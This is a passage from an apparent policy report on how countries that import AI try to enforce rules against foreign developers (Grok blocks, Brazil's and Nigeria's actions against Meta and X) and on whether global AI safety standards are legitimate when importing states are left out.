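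Kenya's bill would help more with imposing penalties. Only four of the 31 public bodies created specifically for AI have enforcement powers, and one of the four is the Kenyan commissioner, a post that so far exists only in the bill. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

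### Rules that governments do not carry out

Countries do not always apply the laws they pass. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on topics such as children's rights, safety and labour protection. Where a country had an active policy on a topic, the index found evidence that the government had carried it out in 55% of cases overall and 45% in developing countries.

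Developing countries' policies now cover an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the index's first edition. But when these countries have a policy on a topic, it rests on non-binding documents 78% of the time, compared with 42% in developed countries. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition.

The index relies on public evidence, so it may miss inspections that a regulator never announced. It could also overstate enforcement, because a government can start to implement a policy without making any company obey it. The data end in September 2025, before Vietnam passed its AI law.

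In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI, argues that developing countries lack bargaining power more than legal skill. They have to regulate technology they depend on and can't yet replace. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) goes further and argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else. Several governments have tested this by confronting large technology companies.

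### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia followed (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Both governments wanted stronger safeguards. Malaysia's communications regulator also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*).

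Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. Indonesia did so at the start of February, after X, the social network that carries Grok, gave what the ministry called a written commitment to specific improvements. The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again if it found violations.

The two governments avoided most of the difficulties that Kenya's imagined law would face. The images were circulating in public, so the governments did not have to wait for a report from the developer or examine the model to prove it could produce them. They could also block the service without having to collect a fine abroad.

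Indonesia and Malaysia acted before the EU and obtained commitments from X without owning any of the machines that run Grok. They can't take all the credit for those commitments, because the EU opened a formal investigation on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and a case there could cost X far more. Even so, SAIIA's claim that authority follows ownership is too strong.

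A block works best against a service that people can do without. Few hospitals or banks would have stopped working because Grok was unavailable, but cutting off a model that a country's clinics depend on could harm the patients the government wanted to protect. Blocking also does little against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A ministry that can block a chatbot for producing child abuse images could also abuse that power to block one for producing criticism of the president.

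### Two suspension orders in Brazil

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, issued a narrower order. ANPD told Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train generative AI, and set a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta stopped, and also withdrew some generative AI features from Brazil. ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to opt out, and exclude posts from minors' accounts for the time being.

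The fine was tiny for Meta, at most about $3.3 million over a full year. The order probably mattered more, because Meta has a large business in Brazil and would have found it hard to openly defy a regulator there. Brazilians gained more control over their data, but Meta could resume training on adults' posts.

At the end of August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X across the country. The company had refused to block certain accounts and had tried to leave the court's reach by closing its Brazilian office and not naming a legal representative. Moraes also froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls. X eventually named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid R$28.6 million in fines, and it returned in October.

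The court had leverage because Musk had another business with money in Brazil. A court could seize much less from a frontier developer that sells only remote access to a model and has no local staff or related company. Critics of the order argued that it restricted political speech.

### Nigeria against Meta

Nigeria has gone furthest in trying to fine a foreign technology company. The table draws on a statement by the competition regulator, the FCCPC, and on Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026), allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* and Rijo's *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (2026).

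| Who acted | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competition regulator, July 2024 | $220 million | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025. Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026. |
| Data protection regulator, February 2025 | $32.8 million | The regulator wrote it off in October 2025. |
| Advertising regulator | ₦60 billion | A court struck it down in June 2026. |
| Lagos court, September 2026 | $100,000 | The court gave Meta eight weeks to comply. |

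The competition case began with a 38-month investigation into how Meta and WhatsApp treated Nigerians' data. The tribunal ordered the companies to let users control how WhatsApp shares their data and to return to the 2016 data-sharing rules, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*. Meta threatened to withdraw its services from Nigeria, and the regulator answered that leaving would not free the company from liability, as the Press Council of South Africa's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) recounts.

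Orders about conduct may matter more than the fine. The freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) suggested that Meta might treat the $220 million fine as a cost of doing business, but called the orders on consent highly significant.

Nigeria's data protection regulator gave up both its fine and its orders in a settlement with Meta. It had ordered Meta to get users' express consent before using their data to target ads based on what they do online, and to stop sending their data abroad without approval. In the settlement, Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve data protection and agreed to pay the regulator's legal fees. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told the newspaper Premium Times (via allAfrica) that the main obligations in the deal were already in Nigerian law. The regulator's spokesperson defended the deal as a way to correct bad practices without relying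 only on fines. The regulator has since launched a privacy scheme with Meta's support, according to Telecompaper's *Nigerian Data Protection Commission starts scheme to check Meta privacy safeguarding*.

In September 2026, a Lagos judge revived part of what the regulator had dropped, ruling that Meta can't rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them for advertising. The $100,000 award is trivial for Meta, but the ruling could affect how it advertises to tens of millions of people. Courts can therefore be a useful second route to enforcement when a regulator settles.

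Dependence explains only some of Nigeria's difficulties. Meta's threat to leave was credible because so many Nigerians use its services, and the threat may have influenced the settlement. But the court struck down the ₦60 billion penalty because the advertising regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. Better legal preparation could have avoided that defeat, regardless of who owned the technology.

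### When leaving is cheaper than complying

A company has a financial reason to leave a country when it expects to earn less future profit there than it would spend on compliance and future fines. A fine for past conduct matters less to this decision if the company must pay it either way. Such a fine is a reason to leave only if leaving would put the company's money out of the court's reach.

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. OpenAI contested the fine and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned, which implies revenue of roughly €750,000. EU data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine was more than 25 times OpenAI's Italian revenue.

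OpenAI stayed in Italy even though its past revenue there would not have justified staying, presumably because it expected the Italian market to grow and because leaving would not have freed it from the same law in the rest of the EU. Kenya has a smaller market and does not share its data protection law with a bloc like the EU, so a penalty of that size might persuade a developer to stop serving Kenyans.

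Many importers instead set fines too small for developers to notice. The top fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which fewer than 100 subscribers paying $20 a month would cover in a year. Brazil's bill caps fines at R$50 million, which would take 37,500 such subscribers. ChatGPT almost certainly has more paying users than that in Brazil, a country of over 200 million people.

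Nigeria's $220 million penalty is harder to judge. It is about $3.70 for each of the 60 million Nigerians whose data Meta handles. Meta does not publish its revenue in Nigeria, but its worldwide revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $220 million every half day, so it could easily pay. Its reluctance probably has more to do with the orders on consent, which could reduce its advertising revenue every year, and with the example a Nigerian victory would set for other countries.

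Companies sometimes withdraw only the part of a service that a law makes expensive. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. An AI developer could keep its chatbot in a country but switch off medical advice or image generation. This might be good for the importing country if the feature was dangerous, but bad if people relied on it.

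### Trade pressure

A government that regulates American technology companies may face pressure from the American government. In February 2025, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. That August, he threatened countries that kept such measures with higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The threat to limit chip exports is particularly serious for a country trying to build its own AI industry.

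Canada gave way and dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it. Brazil enacted a law to protect children online that September, even though the United States had opened a trade investigation in July that covered, among other things, Brazil's treatment of American social media companies.

Malaysia promised in an October 2025 trade agreement not to impose digital services taxes on American companies, but blocked Grok less than three months later. So trade pressure may work better against taxes than against rules on child abuse images, since few American politicians would want to defend such images, but three countries are too few to be sure.

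The larger effect could be to keep some provisions from being proposed. A minister whose country sells much of its harvest to the United States might quietly drop a clause on foreign developers before a bill reaches parliament. The Kenyan reporting rule would probably attract little attention in Washington because it costs developers almost nothing, but a rule that let Kenya order changes to a model would be much more exposed to US pressure.

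### Do EU rules protect importers too?

If importers can't bind foreign developers, they might still benefit from the rules of a bigger market that can. Companies around the world rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's data protection law, and many used the same systems everywhere. Legal scholars call this spread of EU standards the Brussels Effect.

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether AI will follow the same pattern. Christoph (2026) argues that it mostly won't, because companies can divide AI compliance by market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if EU rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

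Iradukunda (2025) argues that this exception already covers a lot. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model rather than to particular products. Making a separate version of the model for each market would be costly, so the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

Whether a safeguard adopted for one government protects people in other countries depends on the kind of safeguard. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data to satisfy the EU, Kenyans benefit as much as Germans. But the Kenyan government doesn't automatically receive a risk assessment sent to the EU. Filters outside the model can apply everywhere or only in certain countries. The News reports that xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market by excluding pornographic content, which suggests that a developer can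 adjust some safeguards country by country. Even a safeguard trained into the model may work less well in Kiswahili than in English.

Ndatse said that the privacy controls Meta shows Nigerians are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. He saw no sign of controls designed for Nigerian law. European rules therefore helped Nigerians only with problems that Europeans also had.

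The protection also depends on how firmly the EU enforces its rules. The code of practice is voluntary, and Iradukunda warns that the AI Office has too few resources for its task. Iradukunda proposes that importing countries keep a database of serious incidents, using the same categories as the EU's code, and share it with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers, test their models and restrict sales in Europe. Kenya lacks these powers, but its evidence could give the EU a reason to use them. The EU would still decide which cases to pursue, and it might not prioritize a fault that appears only in Kiswahili.

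### Should importers regulate only deployment?

AI policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to control how others build models. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind an American government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that these countries can achieve more by governing how people and organisations use AI.

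Schwab and colleagues say that most importing states already regulate the organizations that deploy AI. The great majority of the rules they found concern purchasing, public services, platforms and financial firms. But they argue that these rules aren't enough, because duties on deployers can't easily replace duties on developers. Training largely determines what a model can do, and no single application shows all of its capabilities.

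Which side is right depends on the danger. The Kenyan health ministry could prevent many wrong doses, without help from California, by requiring clinic nurses to check the chatbot's advice. But no rule for Kenyan clinics would stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to design a pathogen. Leicht's advice therefore suits the harms that importers prioritize better than those that laboratories prioritize.

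Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy without claiming power over how developers train models. Under Japan's 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must provide evidence that it meets set requirements, and it is checked again after a major update. Leicht accepts that such conditions apply regardless of where a model comes from, but warns against conditions that favour domestic suppliers, because these could leave a country with worse technology.

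Kenya could put its 72-hour reporting rule in the same kind of contract. The health ministry would refuse to buy a chatbot unless the start-up promised to report serious harm, and the start-up would need a matching promise from the model's developer. A single clinic could hardly negotiate that with OpenAI or Anthropic. An agency that buys for every public hospital in Kenya would have a better chance, and several East African governments buying together would have an even better one.

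## Whether global safety standards are legitimate without importers

Kenya can set conditions for one supplier through a purchasing contract, but the contract doesn't settle what counts as a dangerous capability or how thoroughly a developer must test for it. Companies, a few governments and some international bodies set those standards, mostly without Kenya. The standards are legitimate for Kenyans if they have good reason to accept them, regardless of whether developers follow them or a powerful state enforces them.

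### Four tests of legitimacy

State consent is the oldest of the four tests. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that states are free and equal, however small, and that a treaty binds only those that agree to it. By this test, a standard is legitimate if every state it binds has accepted it.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that every person affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in making them. This is a much stronger requirement than consent, because a decision can affect people whom it doesn't bind. It may be too strong, because taken literally it would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything, as Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. A more workable version gives people more say when they have more at stake.

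Fair procedure is a third test. Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states feel drawn to follow a rule when they believe it was made through the right process. For an AI standard, that process could include published drafts, stated reasons, an equal chance to speak and a way to challenge the outcome.

The fourth test is results. In a 1970 book on democratic theory, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy from people's input and legitimacy from output, meaning how well a government solves people's shared problems.

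Suppose the United States and China agreed in private that their developers must remove instructions for making pathogens from training data. The agreement would pass the consent test, since it binds only two states and both accepted it. It would probably also do well on results, because removing the instructions would protect people everywhere. But it would fail Dahl's test, since a pandemic would affect everyone and only two governments had a say, and it would fail Franck's because it was secret. A resolution that every government debated and voted on could pass Dahl's and Franck's tests but achieve little if developers ignored it.

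### Who took part, and what they could decide

| Forum | Who took part or signed | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | A declaration on frontier risks |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level, 27 and the EU at ministers' level | Declarations, and voluntary commitments by 16 companies |
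| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or the UK | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | A voluntary declaration, mostly on access and use |
| Network of safety institutes, from November 2024 | Ten founding members, with Kenya the only African one | Joint tests, with no power over developers |
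| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | 46 member states, the EU and eleven others | A binding treaty, not in force by mid-2026 |
| UN scientific panel, from February 2026 | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Reports that do not prescribe policy |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | 163 national delegations | Discussion, and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary pledges |

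Importers took part in all of these forums. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India all hosted summits, and none of them has a frontier developer if Google DeepMind counts as American. Most of the states that negotiated the European treaty are importers too. The governments most often missing were poorer ones, especially in Africa and the Pacific, so rich importers helped write the standards largely without them.

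Before the Delhi summit, Okolo and Raji criticized a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in these meetings. India's turn as host partly answered that complaint. The agenda also changed from host to host. Britain held a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and severe risks received less attention each time. The change of hosts only partly explains this, because the US government also lost interest in safety declarations between 2023 and 2025. Still, the shift suggests that setting a summit's agenda can matter more than signing its declaration.

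No summit declaration was binding. The voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul did the most to change developers' behaviour, and they let each company choose its own thresholds.

### A treaty that African states cannot yet join

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only binding treaty in the table. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions based substantially on AI. The harms it addresses are close to those that many African and Latin American governments put first.

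The Council of Europe lists eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate the text: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay from Latin America, along with Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, when the text was already final.

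Uruguay signed that September, the first Latin American country to do so, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which includes signatures up to June 2026, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The other four Latin American countries had taken part in the negotiations but had not signed.

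According to the Council of Europe (2025), a country that didn't negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. The country must also help pay for monitoring. One party could therefore keep Kenya out. That may be unlikely, because eight non-European countries signed the organisation's earlier convention on data protection, as Okolo and Raji note. If Kenya joined, it would have a voice in monitoring the treaty, but it would have to accept the original text.

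The convention therefore does well on consent, because it binds only states that have joined. It does badly on giving all affected people a say, and it will have few results to judge until it enters into force.

### The UN panel, the Geneva dialogue and the Paris Call

The United Nations includes many more countries but has much less power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the scientific panel and the dialogue, and limited them to non-military AI. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

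The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

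The United States, which has the most frontier developers, rejected the most inclusive process. The panel can publish a report without American consent, but a future UN standard would need American cooperation to change what most frontier developers do.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, but 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, chose the main topics and wrote the summary. The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, and a third is not guaranteed. The next co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities around the second meeting.

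In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, Tanner and colleagues report, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters because the consent test counts governments, whereas Dahl's counts people. The organisations that made submissions were not a representative sample of people either, but their answers are a reason not to assume that a government shares its citizens' priorities.

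The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found growing agreement: AI's promise for development, unequal access to skills and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. People who fear that wider participation will dilute work on severe risks can point to this result. But the panel drew its members from the same range of countries and still gave catastrophic harm a prominent place, so the dilution may come more from the diplomatic process than from which countries take part.

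The Paris Call took the opposite approach, with a small group of signatories. France, Canada and four other countries signed it on 9 November with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A small group can often agree on more than a large one, but this one's commitments were still fairly weak.

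### Why importers should have a say

People in importing countries bear risks they did not choose. A developer earns money from a more capable model, and its home country gains tax revenue and influence. Someone in Kenya may get a useful product but also shares the danger if something goes badly wrong.

One reply is that importers can choose not to buy the models. This reply is fairly strong for faulty products. Kenya's health ministry can refuse a chatbot that gives bad advice, so it has a fairly weak claim to a say in how a foreign company builds chatbots. The reply fails for a pandemic or a model that escapes human control, because a country that banned AI completely would still be in danger. The case for including importers is therefore strongest for standards on severe risks, such as when a company may release a model or publish its parameters. Most importers' strategies hardly mention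 these risks, so their governments may have their best claim to a say on a subject they have not prepared for.

The other argument is that whoever writes a standard decides which harms count. A severity threshold set in billions of dollars can exclude a disaster that would ruin a small state. An incident database with no category for wrong medical advice won't show how often it happens. At the 2025 Brookings event *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that "AI safety" has no perfect translation in Spanish and no clear definition in Latin America. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher, objected that the field worries about hypothetical systems while data centres already consume water and power in the Pacific.

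A defender of narrow standards can answer that a treaty on nuclear weapons doesn't need a chapter on malaria. This is a good answer as long as everyone treats the standard as narrow. It fails if purchasers start to read "passed the safety evaluation" as "safe for patients", or if nearly all the money for testing goes to severe risks. The argument about which harms count therefore applies mainly to definitions, thresholds, incident categories and the choice of test languages. It applies much less to the technical details of a filter for biological weapons, apart from the languages in which the filter must work.

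Okolo and Raji also want Global Majority countries to help originate agreements, rather than sign them after others have drafted them. They cite the OECD's 2019 AI principles as an example of a standard backed by few Global Majority members. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the principles without being members.

They show which countries were missing from many forums, but not which clauses would have been different if those countries had attended. Their statement that no Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's convention is now out of date. They do show that importers can organise by themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI and a proposal for a $60 billion fund.

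### Why a few states might decide alone

Severe harm may occur before a world conference can be held. When the UN panel published its first report, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations (2026)). These warnings came from an inclusive body, so urgency shouldn't be dismissed as producers' excuse for keeping others out.

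Urgency can justify a temporary rule against an irreversible harm, such as a requirement for stronger protection of a model's parameters, but it is a poor reason to fix the meaning of "severe" for a decade without consulting most of the world. A rule made quickly could have an expiry date, so that producer countries would need wider agreement to renew it.

Small groups have not been especially fast either. The Council of Europe's committee drafted its convention in about two years, but the treaty still needed four more ratifications in mid-2026, 21 months after it opened for signature. In about the same time, the UN went from deciding to create a scientific panel to publishing the panel's first report. The comparison is imperfect because a report is much easier to produce than a treaty, but including nearly everyone did not cause the convention's delay.

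The case for leaving decisions to a small group of experts is stronger for some decisions than for others. Few people can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a vote by 193 governments would not make their measurements more accurate. But biologists have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept in return for faster progress.

Importing countries also have some of the expertise on severe risks. At the Brookings event, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia that have hundreds of thousands of operators and cost Americans billions of dollars a year. He argued that cybersecurity tests should draw on regional knowledge of how these criminals work. An American laboratory that designed its tests alone could underestimate how much its model would help the scammers.

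The best argument for acting without importers is that a rule for a few developers can protect everyone. Whether it does depends on the safeguard, as with EU rules. Removing dangerous biology from training data helps people everywhere, but restrictions on access can shut importers out, as the US order of June 2026 did. Someone also has to check the results. If nobody tests a safeguard in Hausa, its designers can't honestly claim that it protects Hausa speakers. Meeting Scharpf's test therefore sometimes requires importers to take part, even though the test seems to make their participation unnecessary.

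### Who speaks for people in importing countries

Members of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, want to move the AI debate from ethics that favour the Global North to digital sovereignty and development rights, according to SAIIA, a South African research institute. In a 2025 statement from Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders said the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance. South Africa similarly argued, as G20 president that year, that developing countries should help write AI rules instead of merely applying them.

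But China is a producer, and its interests differ from those of the other members. It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and that participants at an expert forum in July noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Some saw it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Importers that replaced American standards with Chinese ones would not necessarily gain more influence over those standards.

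Civil society groups reject both producers' dominance. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published with the Global South Alliance three days before the Geneva dialogue, says the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". The two coalitions want an end to the extraction of labour, minerals and data on unfair terms, action against corporate impunity, fairer data governance and publicly owned computing power. They also want to apply to AI the climate agreements' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but those with more responsibility and resources do more.

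These demands are mainly about who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens. A standard could satisfy all of them and still fail to prevent a pandemic. After the dialogue, five coalitions, including the two that wrote the earlier statement, produced a broader list of proposed bans or moratoria. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) lists biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring alongside AI that significantly increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. So these groups treated the laboratories' priorities as compatible with their own.

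Governments may be less willing to ban surveillance. At the vote on the UN panel, Iran's representative said that developing countries must be heard. A UN fact-finding mission had reported in March 2025 that the Iranian authorities used drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory hijab. When such a government demands a seat, it may be seeking to protect itself as much as its people. A standard that most states accept could then pass the consent test because it does not restrict their police. The Council of Europe's convention also lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law.

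This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that producers should decide alone. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies. China is a leading supplier of the technology, and American companies sell it too. The objection applies most strongly to standards on policing, identity systems and censorship, where a government's interests can directly oppose those of its citizens. It applies less to standards on engineered pandemics, because even a repressive government has good reason to want the same protection as its people.

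More seats for civil society would help, though these groups are also unelected. Their experience in Geneva was mixed, and the five coalitions asked for help with visas, earlier confirmation of speakers and more direct exchange with governments. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Nairobi-based Lawyers Hub, complained that even well-meaning discussions are concentrated in Geneva, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

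Including countries in discussions can also hide their lack of influence. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution includes people from the Global South while the structures that harm them stay in place. The G7 summit in June 2026 may be an example. France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions, but the seven members adopted the declarations. Such an invitation still has some value, because a Kenyan official may change a few minds, but Png argues that the host shouldn't count it as the remedy.

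### Votes, agendas, annexes and travel money

Giving importing countries a vote is the most obvious remedy, but one vote per country could produce standards that the countries with frontier developers refuse to follow. A similar problem arose with international food standards in 2012, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner. Although the vote followed the procedure, the EU, a major market, did not accept the result and kept its ban.

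The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule for countries with divided interests. If its parties can't reach consensus on tightening controls, the change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could require separate majorities of producers and importers. But with only two producers, the United States and China, a majority means both, so each would have a veto. Importers could block a bad standard, but they would need both producers' consent to adopt a good one. The rule would suit definitions and thresholds meant to last but would be too slow for an emergency.

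Producers would give up less by granting importers the right to set the agenda. The UN already requires one co-chair from a developing country, and Okolo and Raji propose rotating leadership and regional working groups with real power to decide. Each region could be entitled to add one harm to every joint test. Africa might choose harmful medical advice in Kiswahili, and Southeast Asia might choose scams. This would change what evaluators measure even if importers had no vote on the final standard, but it would not force developers to act on bad results.

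Regional annexes could adapt a common standard to local conditions. The UN convention on desertification (1994) has annexes for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and two parts of Europe. At the Brookings event, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies proposed a similar approach for AI, in which each region would take what suits it from a broad global definition of safety. The common part could cover weapons and loss of control, while an African annex could cover unreliable electricity, mobile money fraud and thresholds scaled to small economies.

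Developers might treat the annexes as optional, and producers might keep control of the common standard, which matters most. Some local knowledge therefore belongs in the common standard because, for example, a weapons filter that fails in Hausa endangers everyone.

Funding delegations is the easiest remedy to adopt, and without it the other remedies would mostly benefit countries that already have large foreign ministries. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, governments had to follow the G7 summit, the US-led Pax Silica summit, the UN dialogue, two other UN-related meetings in Geneva and China's conference in Shanghai. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) argues that this fragmentation has often pushed developing countries' priorities aside. He wants the panel to map the forums and to press for resources so that poorer countries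 can take part.

The UN resolution only encourages donors to pay for travel, though it requires them to disclose their contributions. Paying for a minister's trip also gives a country less influence than paying for a permanent official who reads every draft. The Geneva meeting drew 163 delegations, so low attendance was probably not the main problem. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab told the meeting that the lack of oversight capacity is one of the least discussed divides in AI. Several years of funding for a small shared team of lawyers and technical experts, perhaps one for each region, would let a country such as Malawi or Fiji propose its own wording before the larger delegations settle the text.
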